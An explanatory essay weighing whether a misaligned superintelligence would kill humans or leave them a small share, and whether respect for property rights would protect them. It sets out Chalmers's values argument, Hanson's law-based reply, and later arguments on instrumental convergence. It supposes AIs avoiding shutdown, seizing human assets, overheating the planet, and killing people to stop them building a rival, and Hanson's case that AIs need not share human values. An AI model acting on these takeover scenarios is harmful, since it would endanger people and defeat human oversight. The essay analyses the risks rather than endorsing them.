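# Extinction or a Small Share: What a Misaligned Superintelligence Would Leave Humans, and Whether Property Rights Would Protect Them

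## Chalmers's claim and the outcomes it covers

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than the ablest human. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to people if one existed and its goals differed from human goals. The philosopher David Chalmers said in 2010 that a powerful enough AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. The economist Robin Hanson quoted that warning in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010). He holds that whether such systems obey the law matters more than whether they share human values. If they respected human property, people could live on their savings as a small minority in a much larger economy.

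Whether humans would survive is a separate question from whether anyone would respect their property. A prisoner can live for decades without property. In principle, a people could also die out even if nobody took anything from them, because the income from their savings no longer bought enough food.

### The vocabulary

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of artificial intelligence by comparison with humans. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Most writers use "superintelligence" to mean AI++. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers later gives the more concrete example of a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He considers the gap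 between that being and a human at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog.

He expects AI++ because a machine that is better than humans at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could do the same in turn, and so on. He thinks this will happen within centuries "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, whether a catastrophe, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He says the argument's weak point is the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, since returns might diminish. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the leading AI companies have made smarter-than-human AI their explicit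 goal.

A system is misaligned if its goals differ from human values, whether it is hostile or indifferent to people. Takeover means that AI systems gain control which humans cannot reverse. A takeover need not kill anyone, so it is distinct from extinction, the death of all humans. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" more narrowly, for misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes power that they acquire by paying or trading with humans, so long as they largely keep their side of the deals. That exception matters to the dispute with Hanson. If machines came to earn and buy nearly everything without breaking a contract, humans would no longer run the world, but this would not be a takeover by Greenblatt's definition.

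Greenblatt also guesses that, if a takeover in his sense occurs, the chance of extinction is about 25 percent and the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as one researcher's view that a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

A person has a property right in a resource when others respect, or an enforcer upholds, their claim to control it. This differs from having the physical power to keep it. A bedridden widow can own a house that any burglar could take from her, because neighbours, police and courts treat it as hers. Expropriation is taking property without the owner's consent or full payment, by force or by changing the law. Hanson's answer to Chalmers requires that people be able to hold property among superintelligent machines roughly as the widow does among stronger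 neighbours.

### The argument about values

Chalmers numbers his premises for the arrival of AI++ but gives his argument about values in prose. The list below numbers the steps of that argument too.

1. In a world with AI++, what the AI++ values largely determines what happens.
2. If the AI++ is neutral on something that humans value, humans cannot expect the world to preserve that thing in the long run.
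3. A system with the wrong values is at least neutral on, and perhaps hostile to, some of the things that humans value.
4. So if a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values, humans can expect disaster "relative to our values".

Chalmers uses "values" broadly, to cover goals, desires and preferences. He admits that describing an AI++ in these terms may be a sort of anthropomorphism, since it might be too foreign for the description to be useful, but he keeps the description as a working assumption.

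He hedges the premise about control, saying only that what an AI++ values "may" largely determine events. One reason for the hedge appears earlier in his paper, where he lists the capacity to take over the world among those that might or might not grow along with the capacity for self-improvement, and leaves how far they go together as a substantive open question. He also writes of "an AI++" in the singular. If there were many such systems, with different aims and comparable strength, the outcome would depend on how they dealt with one another rather than on any one system's values alone.

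The argument depends mostly on the premise about neutrality. A neutral system gives human existence no weight, for or against, when it compares plans. Humans therefore survive only if the plan it ranks highest happens to leave them room, or if something outside its values gives it a reason to leave them alone. Hanson's argument about law amounts to a claim that such an outside reason could exist. Chalmers's argument also has a small logical gap. Saying that humans "cannot expect" to survive means that they have no good grounds for confidence that they will, which is weaker than saying that they should expect to die. Chalmers concludes the stronger claim, so he needs to explain why a neutral system would act in ways that kill people. He mentions competition for space and energy, but only briefly and in another part of the paper.

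Chalmers considers whether a superintelligence could have bad values at all. David Hume held that a being can want anything, however rational it is. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, then an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion, and people could presumably expect AI++ to be benign. Chalmers points out that either assumption could be false. He leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

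None of this is a prediction that AI++ will have the wrong values. Chalmers thinks that one route to it, copying and enhancing human brains, would probably produce systems with roughly human values. But his warning applies "at any point" in the series of machines, and a series that starts with good values may not end with them. In a crisis, for instance, a well-meaning system might have to build a powerful successor immediately to save the world, without time to get the successor's values right.

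### Two systems that are not hostile

Chalmers gives two examples of such systems, and neither is hostile to humans. One values scientific progress and is neutral on human existence, and he concludes that humans could not expect to survive it in the long run. Suppose, for example, that the system scores each plan as S + 0 × H, where S is the amount of science the plan yields and H is the number of humans it leaves alive. A plan that spares the world's farmland yields 1,000 units of science, while a plan that covers the farmland with laboratories yields 1,001 but starves everyone. The system picks the laboratories, and would do so even for a gain of a thousandth of a unit, because H is multiplied by zero.

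Human scientists might be safe for a while because they add to S, but that protection ends once machines do the research better and with fewer resources. The result also depends heavily on human lives having a weight of exactly zero. With eight billion people, a weight of one five-billionth of a unit per person would total 1.6 units, enough to reverse the choice. Whether so small a weight would save anyone depends on how much would have to be given up to spare people.

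The other system does value human existence, but only as part of valuing all conscious or intelligent life. Chalmers is more guarded about this case, calling the chances of human survival "at best unclear". The difficulty is that other beings can replace humans. If the energy and space that keep one person alive could run a hundred conscious machines, a system that only counts conscious lives would gain ninety-nine by making the exchange. Chalmers's system might still refuse, perhaps because it treats a death as worse than a new life is good, or because it values variety among minds, but Chalmers does not specify it closely enough to say. The example should still worry anyone who hopes to protect people by making machines generally benevolent, because benevolence toward all minds gives no special weight to human ones.

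### What "disaster" includes

Both examples describe threats to humanity's survival, but the conclusion Chalmers draws from them covers more than extinction. A system might care a great deal whether humans live but be neutral on whether they govern themselves. By his premises, people could then expect to survive but lose their self-government, which would also be a disaster relative to human values.

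People in the AI industry use "doom" just as loosely. Some mean literal human extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. The same article cites an estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction. Both figures are personal guesses, and Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

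Later in his paper, Chalmers considers four options for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++. The first is extinction. Under isolation, humans carry on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, they share a world with the machines as lesser beings. Under integration, they become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains or moving their minds into computers. Chalmers prefers integration. He compares isolation to a country that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere, and he doubts that inferiority would work, given how much faster the machines would run. He also thinks inferiority would greatly diminish the significance of human lives, though it might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else.

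"Inferiority" is too coarse a word for the dispute with Hanson. A captive and a pensioner may be equally weak compared with the people around them, but the pensioner can turn down an offer for her house, sell some shares, and leave the rest to a niece. They differ in their property rights, which Chalmers's four options do not mention. Three outcomes illustrate this difference.

| Outcome | What happens to people | What happens to what they own | Nearest of Chalmers's options |
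|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All die | It passes to others | Extinction |
| Survival without rights | They live for as long as, and in whatever way, the AI systems allow | The AI systems can take it at will | Isolation or inferiority |
| Survival with property but a small share | They live on what they own | Others respect it, but it is a small part of all wealth and buys little influence | Inferiority, or isolation by choice |

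Marginalisation is the general term for humans surviving with a small share of resources and little influence, with or without property rights. Integration has no row of its own because it concerns what people might become, and an enhanced person can keep or lose property like anyone else. It also doesn't count as extinction if people choose it freely, since Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research exclude humans who make an informed decision to remake themselves as something very inhuman.

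How much the differences between these outcomes matter depends on the kind of value. Chalmers distinguishes subjective value, which is how good a world would be for a particular person and those she cares about, from objective value, which is how good it is from a neutral standpoint that the world exists.

The outcomes differ enormously in subjective value for a person alive now. Extinction means her death and the deaths of her children. Survival without rights could mean a tolerable life or a wretched one, and she would have no say in which. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and house the survivors in a shelter. With secure property rights, she could at least demand payment before anyone built on her land, and she might end up richer than she is today even if her share of the world's wealth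 shrank to almost nothing.

Someone who cares about how the whole future is used would see little difference between extinction and a very small human share. Suppose that humans keep one millionth of all the resources that any civilization from Earth will ever reach. That could be a vast fortune for eight billion people, but the rest would go to purposes that no human chose. Measured by how all those resources are used, extinction is worse by only one part in a million. Greenblatt reasons similarly. He expects that a takeover that killed nobody would still disempower humans and probably make the future much less good, and he doubts that raising the chance of extinction given a takeover from 10 percent to 90 percent should much alter what people do about AI today.

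On that view, all three outcomes are losses only if the machines use their share poorly. Chalmers allows that the wholesale replacement of humans by other systems, though plausibly bad subjectively, might be good objectively, at least for those who think a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity. Such a person could see no loss in a world without humans, even though the people the machines replaced would have lost everything.

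## Hanson's reply that law matters more than shared values

Hanson was arguing for law over shared values before Chalmers published his warning. In 2009 he took part in a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a New York conference where Chalmers also spoke. Most of the two dozen experts at the workshop thought it very important that future robots have the right values, but Hanson came away thinking that law mattered more. He and Chalmers then answered each other in blog posts, a footnote and an academic journal.

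### Choosing a country to retire to

Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He thought people would want a place where their skills were in demand, the things they liked were cheap, and robbers and murderers were kept in check. A retiree would care less about the demand for her skills but would still want low prices and safety. He doubted that anyone would choose by looking up how the inhabitants had answered a survey about their values.

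While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, Hanson thinks people should want them to be able, law-abiding trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell, and will mostly need robots to respect their property. If robots do, humans' "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in the new world. Hanson makes this conditional on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans.

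He allowed that values would still matter a little. A hiker is better off if newcomers dislike her favourite trails, which would otherwise get more crowded, and if they share her taste in food, because more shops would then stock it. He also noted that immigrants could vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were very unhappy. Otherwise he expected peace and productivity to matter far more than taste.

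The analogy shows that people can live safely among neighbours they disagree with, but a Norwegian pensioner in Spain has protections that humans among superintelligences would lack. She can go home, her government would complain if Spain seized her flat, and Spain wants other pensioners to keep coming. Her neighbours also expect to grow old, so they have a reason to want old people protected. That last protection might partly apply to humans, because an AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have some reason to want the old and weak protected. The others depend on having somewhere else to go or someone stronger to appeal to.

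Another difference is that the pensioner can't change what the Spanish value, but the developers of an AI system can try to shape what it wants. Asking about values is therefore much less odd when designing an AI system than when choosing a safe country to live in.

### Whose law

Chalmers replied in footnote 19 of his 2010 paper that an AI will have little incentive to obey human laws if it is much more powerful than humans and its values differ enough from theirs. He added that the AI's own laws may protect humans no better than human laws protect ants.

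Unlike the remark about incentives, which concerns enforcement, the remark about ants concerns whom the law covers. A society of AI systems could have honest courts and honor every contract among its members, yet still treat everyone else however it liked. People with excellent property law can legally dig up an ants' nest to lay a patio, because ants have no property rights.

Hanson's condition that everyone live under the same law would answer the comparison with ants, if it held. Humans would also start from a better position than ants, which never held legal title to anything and could not sign leases. Humans own nearly everything now, so AI systems would have to take away property rights that are already on record. Whether that would deter them depends on how difficult or risky it would be, so the argument again depends on enforcement.

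Even AI systems that never broke the law could ruin humans by changing it. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post on Hanson's blog, imagined 100 trillion AIs outvoting ten billion humans to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive who needed it, but any newcomer would have to buy it at the market price. The same reader pointed out that a little hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth. Hanson's argument therefore requires both that AIs obey the law and that AI majorities cannot easily rewrite it at the expense of a human minority. In 2009 he mentioned that danger only in passing, when he discussed immigrants who vote.

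### Strangers, richer neighbours and thieves

In April 2010 Hanson responded to Chalmers's paper with *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He argued that people fear robots for the same three reasons they fear foreigners.

Hanson says that differing values matter mainly to the fear of strangers, which has little relevance in the modern world. Early humans could keep the peace only with people they knew, who looked and talked as they did, so it was probably safest to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since let very different people live in peace. Each side has to know what behaviour to expect from the other and speak a language the other can translate, but they don't need to share values.

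Another fear is of being outbid by richer neighbours for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. Differing values help here, because newcomers who prefer mountains leave the coast to others. Relative wages can also fall, as people who strongly preferred working with horses could expect when cars replaced horses. The horses did far worse, because most could not earn their keep. If someone fears that richer neighbours will threaten her descendants' lives, Hanson answers that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of them alive.

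Hanson agrees that war and theft still happen. He attributes their decline to better ways of making commitments and monitoring others, and little of it to sympathy for distant people. He would rather improve those methods than prepare to exterminate the robots first.

The sea view example works better for tastes than for raw materials. An AI that cares only about prime numbers has no use for the view, but it might want the site for a power station. Jonathan Erhardt (2023) argues in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* that almost any two sets of goals compete, because resources are limited and how far a system can satisfy its goals typically depends on the resources it devotes to them. Different values therefore reduce competition for a particular beach, but not for land or energy in general.

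Values also affect decisions about war and theft. Whether a theft is worth committing depends on what the thief wants, how patient it is, and how much it minds punishment. Monitoring is also difficult. Governments can watch each other with spies and satellites, but a human could hardly monitor a system that surpasses her in intelligence as much as she surpasses a mouse. Other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring, and they would need a reason to report honestly.

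Hanson complained that Chalmers never says exactly why the wrong values would bring disaster. The complaint is partly fair, because Chalmers's argument about neutrality has a gap. But Hanson's post does not mention the ants, which Chalmers had raised in direct reply to him.

### What Hanson thinks people should worry about

Hanson added a note to the post on 6 April because the comments showed that readers were missing his main point. He was claiming that people's obsession with how much robots' values differ *overall* from human ones distracts them from worrying effectively, not that there was nothing to fear from robots or that their values made no difference. He proposed two better priorities. First, humans and robots should live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include some of each. Second, each group should keep the peace within itself through the same or similar institutions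 as those that keep the peace between the groups, and these institutions should treat humans and robots as alike as possible.

Hanson still sees a danger in a world where humans and robots are divided and the robots have no use for the humans' courts. The robots could then abolish those courts and lose nothing.

Chalmers suggests creating the first systems in a virtual world from which nothing can leak out, so that people can study them before letting them into ours. Permanent confinement would be the segregation that Hanson warns about, but he has no objection to testing AI systems. The two proposals therefore conflict only if the confinement lasts long enough for humans and machines to develop separate interests and institutions.

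### Is obeying the law a value?

In Chalmers's broad sense of "value", an AI's wish to obey the law is itself a value, and a very useful one. His list of things that people might want AI systems to value includes human survival, obedience to human commands, peace and justice. If by "law-abiding" Hanson means that an AI wants to obey the law, he is proposing a shorter list of values to instil rather than an alternative to values. Anyone who doubts that developers can instil the longer list may also doubt that they can instil the shorter one.

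An AI could also obey the law without caring about it. Suppose two AI systems each rent a warehouse from a human. One pays because it wants to obey the law, and the other pays only to avoid a penalty. Nobody could tell them apart by their conduct while the law was enforced, but if every court and police force disappeared, only the first would keep paying.

Hanson relies mostly on penalties. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he wrote that mainly threats of legal punishment and social disapproval, rather than ingrained altruism or morality, enforce laws and norms. This makes his claim an alternative to Chalmers's, since a penalty can restrain a system whatever its goals are, as long as it wants something the penalty would take away. But his claim depends on somebody being able to impose the penalty, whereas a system that valued the law for its own sake would need no enforcer.

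### The old and the young

In his reply to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Hanson treated superintelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and the conflict that Chalmers feared as an ordinary conflict between generations. Overlapping generations compete for resources, and older people dislike how younger people think. Hanson acknowledged that, in the extreme, a new generation might exterminate an old one. But in rich countries, strangers usually honour the promises that retirees rely on, even if retirees lose some of their money to crime, fraud, taxes and inflation.

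Hanson's remedy, which *Chalmers Reply #2* quotes, was strong enforcement of contracts for retirement and bequests. Older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to keep some of the old loyalties. He hoped that everyone would come to depend on such contracts so deeply that descendants would be afraid to break them, in case contract law as a whole collapsed. In his journal reply he also admitted that courts now enforce few bequests of this kind, out of distaste for letting the dead control the living. His scheme would therefore require changing the law as well as preserving it.

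Hanson thought superintelligence would come without any special explosion. He estimated that the number of human foragers doubled roughly every hundred thousand years, the number of farmers roughly every thousand, and the industrial economy about every fifteen. A similar jump in the growth rate would make the economy double every few months or less. Average IQ scores have also risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this rise would yield only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++, and that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up he needed.

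The comparison with generations is most reassuring when change is gradual. Parents and children usually overlap for decades, share a language and need each other at different ages. Hanson himself used faster change to explain why conflict would grow, in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints the reply in full. Muehlhauser and Salamon had argued that humans could not negotiate with superior machines, because the machines could produce anything humans offered more effectively themselves. They warned that machines not specifically programmed to preserve what humans value might then destroy humans as a side effect.

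Hanson quoted the passage but replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants". He said it hardly mattered whether descendants were made of metal or meat. He argued that as change accelerates, each lifetime sees more of it, so people live alongside successors who are stronger and stranger than those their parents lived alongside. He called the wish to fix the successors' values in advance "value totalitarianism", because it would require thorough control over everything that shapes values. Either every team building AI would have to agree on good values, or the first team to succeed would need to have good values and stop all the others. He doubted this could work and feared the concentration of power it would need, though he admitted it belonged among the options.

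The substitution assumes that AI systems resemble descendants in the respects that keep old people safe, which is what Hanson has to show. The person who reprinted the reply objected that one can also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus a "descendant", but nobody would treat it like a child. A commenter on the reprint added that humans have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Hanson's reply also doesn't answer the point about negotiation, which applies whatever the stronger party is called.

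### What humans could offer

Chalmers made a similar point in his 2012 reply to Hanson. The gap in power between humans and AI systems would be enormous, unlike the gap between old and young. He therefore thought it far from clear that humans could pay the systems enough to offset what they would gain by doing something else, or that the systems would have much incentive to respect the existing legal system. He argued that both depend greatly on the systems' values and motives. Even similar values would not guarantee safety, as the dealings between indigenous and invading societies suggest. He concluded that anyone who takes Hanson's route must still make sure that AI values "fall within an appropriate range".

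An owner can offer more than her labour. Suppose a woman owns a mine that earns 100 a year after other costs, and pays an AI 30 of it to run the mine. If the AI seizes the mine, it keeps all 100, so it gains 70 a year unless someone makes the theft cost more than that. If she raised its pay to 60, it would gain only 40 by stealing, but her own income would also fall to 40. At 100, it would gain nothing by stealing, but she would have no income from the mine. She can use pay to make theft less attractive only by giving up income from her property, so something else must protect what she keeps. Whether humans have enough to offer therefore depends largely on whether AI systems have a reason to respect the law.

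Chalmers may put too much weight on similarity when he discusses that reason. Two AI systems of about equal strength, one devoted to paperclips and the other to prime numbers, could both want enforceable contracts without having human motives, because fighting would leave them with fewer paperclips and primes. But Chalmers is right that the record of law-keeping comes entirely from humans, who fear punishment and also care about one another to varying degrees. That makes it hard to tell how well punishment would work alone.

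The case changes if one AI system, or a group acting as one, has more power than everyone else combined. Nobody could then punish it, and no rival could refuse to deal with it. Human owners would depend almost entirely on its values, as Chalmers feared.

### Shared values against trade

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, agrees with Hanson that law will matter more in practice, but she objects that he makes shared values look worse than they are. Two people who each want a good holiday for themselves share a value in a sense, but this helps neither of them, and it would make little difference if one wanted a new kitchen instead. It is quite different if one of them wants *the other* to have a good holiday, and this is the kind of sharing people want when they hope for AI systems with human values. Grace compares being able to trade with the world economy to having a world economy that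 wants above all to please you.

In principle, then, shared values are better for people than trade, because a system that cared about someone could help her a great deal even if she had nothing to sell and so gained nothing from a market.

Grace still expects law to matter more because values are hard to check. If nobody can predict what a very intelligent system will do to achieve a goal, nobody can easily tell from its actions which goal it has. Checking whether it has followed a simple rule is easier. She compares this with how people treat companies. An inspector can find out whether a factory gave its workers toilet breaks, but could hardly establish whether its break policy was the best possible by everybody's values. Most people also will not have programmed the AI they deal with, so they would have to trust whoever did.

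This supports Hanson only as long as someone can act on what the inspector finds. Grace accepts this limit and agrees that an AI's values would be the thing to work on if it became so capable that it would inevitably control everything almost at once. But she expects that for a long time no single agent will be more powerful than all of human society, so she favours rules.

### The argument since 2023

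Hanson is franker about the danger in his Quillette article than in his early posts. In what he calls a "grabbier" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize other people's assets, and most humans might then be killed or starve. He adds that any coalition with a temporary majority of force could attempt this. For example, most working adults today could try to kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because a revolution is hard to organise and might make it easier for others to turn on the winners.

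He also argues there that developers and competition will make AI systems think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into jobs designed for humans. This moves him towards Chalmers's position, because he is in effect predicting that AI motives will fall within roughly the appropriate range. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson gives too little support for this prediction, because training a system to fit into the economy need not give it human-like values. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will still protect humans if AIs have most of the hard power.

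A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that clever people could band together and defeat everyone else, but don't because they have varied interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided, so each side in a conflict would include both humans and AIs. Another reader answered that AIs without human-friendly goals could leave humans just as badly off without ever forming a single coalition. Both readers could be right, since competing AIs that never unite against humans may still have no reason to defend them.

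Erhardt describes a more recent exchange in which Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical statement of the argument that AI will bring doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of that argument, pointed him to lists of considerations, but Chalmers saw "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them and eventually suggested his own formulation. Hanson had made a similar complaint about Chalmers in 2010. Others have since developed Hanson's side of the argument. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AI systems that own property would come to rely on the property system and so would not rob or kill humans.

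In Quillette, Hanson writes that a sudden shift to an AI-dominated economy would favour the AIs and the people who own them, or who own the land, energy and hardware they need. Almost everyone else would lose most of their wealth, including the ability to earn a living wage, and most humans might starve without enough charity. He recommends insurance that would pay out if AI suddenly took most jobs. These losses could occur without any theft, and even strict respect for property rights would not protect people who owned nothing.

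What reason would an AI have to respect human property that it could take? And if it did respect that property, what would humans have?

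## Why a superintelligence indifferent to humans might kill them

Chalmers did not explain why an AI that gives human survival no weight would kill people. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to explain this in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He asked only why an AI that was truly indifferent to humans and all other sentient life wouldn't just leave them alone. He did not argue in that post that AI systems will be indifferent. When commenters gave reasons why an AI might care a little, he answered, with growing exasperation, that this was a different subject.

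Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fuller case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, and that this will threaten humanity's survival. The AI they imagine is indifferent to people. It wants many strange things, perhaps millions, and keeping people alive, happy and free is not the best way to get any of them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when such systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

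In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sorts the possible deaths by cause. AIs might kill people to win or keep power, their industry might make Earth unliveable, or they might actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. He agrees with Soares that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep humans alive. They disagree about how likely AIs are to lack such a motive.

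### Why resources help with almost any goal

Most of these arguments rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Steve Omohundro made this observation in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom calls something a convergent instrumental value if having it would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. For example, an AI cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips once someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to keep running. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The digits never run out, so more computers would always help, and so would getting rid of anyone who might interfere.

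Some goals take few resources to achieve. An AI that wanted only one cup of coffee, for instance, would have no use for extra resources, except perhaps to make it more certain of getting the coffee. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with many preferences, some of them open-ended. A single open-ended preference is enough to make extra resources useful, however many the AI already has.

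Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue whatever is useful for a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that an AI would have to want power to an extreme degree before it permanently disempowered humanity, and most people who want more money don't want to rule the world.

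Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that advanced AI systems in general would be dangerous. It is much weaker against Soares's argument, because the AI Soares describes has none of the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

Mathematical results do not fill this gap in the argument either. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an agent tends to do better by keeping more options open. Most such agents would therefore avoid being switched off, which leaves only one option. Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with a huge closed network of harmless states, in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would enter the network and stay forever. If they would, the danger is easy to remedy. If a sensible agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states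 are all much alike, the number of options is a poor guide to what it will do.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds more truth in the idea. Tarsney treats an agent's goals as random, to represent complete ignorance of them, and counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of gambles over outcomes. No agent can do worse by taking a position that offers every option another position does and more, but often each position offers some options that the other lacks.

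Which of two positions gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with a 1/6 chance. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed in A, but has a 5/6 chance in B. An agent that wants only to get one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance in A and a 1/2 chance in B.

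This difficulty largely disappears when power is near absolute, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be well placed whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict most about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power, unless their prospects are already excellent or they would lose a lot by trying. It may predict little about AIs in a crowded world where no one can hope for that much power. Soares is usually writing about the first kind of AI, and Hanson about the second.

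### Matter and energy

People need a living planet and steady sunlight, and an AI could find other uses for both. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Burning all the plants and animals on Earth would therefore yield about ten days' worth of sunlight, and the AI could do it only once. Soares points out that the AI could still use both sources. If it places no value on living things, it will burn them whenever they yield more energy than it takes to gather them. He adds that extra energy early on could let the AI launch space probes sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

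The AI could kill humans without touching Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. Leaving a gap for Earth's light would sacrifice very little of the Sun's energy, but an indifferent AI would gain nothing from leaving one.

People might not be able to pay for the gap through trade. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), answers that this law did not keep horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, or make European settlers trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land. He puts an illustrative price of $77 on Earth's sunlight. Ricardo's law does not guarantee that humans could use that sunlight to make anything a superintelligence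 values as much as what it could make from the same light itself. Nor does the law show that the AI would gain more from trade than from theft.

Soares also doubts that AIs would spare people just because people, though far more powerful than cows, have not wiped them out. He argues that people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful, and that cattle numbers might collapse if laboratories learned to grow meat cheaply. Horse numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, and he thinks the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. By analogy, an AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange her atoms into a better trading partner. Even if usefulness kept the human species alive, it might not protect individual people, since people raise cattle for slaughter.

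If the AI took all the sunlight, almost everyone would die. Only people with their own supply of heat and food would survive, and the AI might want the materials in their shelters too. But the argument holds only if the AI can engineer on that scale, has open-ended goals, and has no reason at all to hold back. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Soares's post, thinks the AI would gain so little by killing people that even a faint preference for or against their survival would matter more.

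### Waste heat and other side effects

Christiano finds it much more plausible that fast industrial growth would wreck the climate, well before anyone enclosed the Sun. The boiling oceans Greenblatt mentions would be an extreme case of such damage.

A superintelligence's machines could kill people by heating the planet, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Human industry now uses about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if Earth had to shed a tenth more heat, that temperature would rise by about 2.4 percent, or 7°C. Doubling the heat would raise it by 19 percent and take the average surface temperature from about 15°C to nearly 70°C. This rough estimate ignores clouds, ice and water vapour, which could make the warming larger or smaller.

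The smaller rise would take about 600 times today's energy use, and the larger about 6,000 times. Hanson himself expects that the economy might one day double every few months. If it doubled every three months and energy use kept pace, industry would reach 600 times today's use in a little over two years and 6,000 times about ten months later. Seven degrees of sudden warming would probably kill a great many people, but not everyone. At 70°C, people could survive only in cooled shelters, and only as long as the AIs let them keep the shelters running.

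Not all energy use heats the planet like this. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses light that would have warmed the ground anyway, so the danger comes from sources such as fusion or sunlight beamed down from space. A commenter on *Prediction: any uncontrollable AI will turn earth into a giant computer* pointed out that computers run best cold and that a solid sphere is the worst shape for getting rid of heat. An AI might therefore put most of its industry elsewhere.

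The AI might also slow down to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks a short delay would be enough, and that an AI that cared even slightly about human survival could be persuaded to accept it. He gives several reasons it might not. The AI could be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long. It could care slightly about people but never act on it, just as human organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities. Or several AIs could be racing for resources and unable to agree on a limit, so any that held back would lose a large share.

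The possibility of a race among AIs complicates Hanson's hopes. Having many AIs of similar strength makes it harder for any one of them to seize everything, but AIs that spared the oceans could lose ground to those that used them.

### Humans as possible builders of a rival

Soares has another argument, which would hold even if people and plants contained no useful energy. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be strong enough to threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them indefinitely, because some would try to outwit the watchers. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky add that the AI could not control when a competitor would be ready, so it might have to strike early. They think a coalition of AIs would reason similarly, since members who had already divided the resources would not want to divide them again with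 a newcomer.

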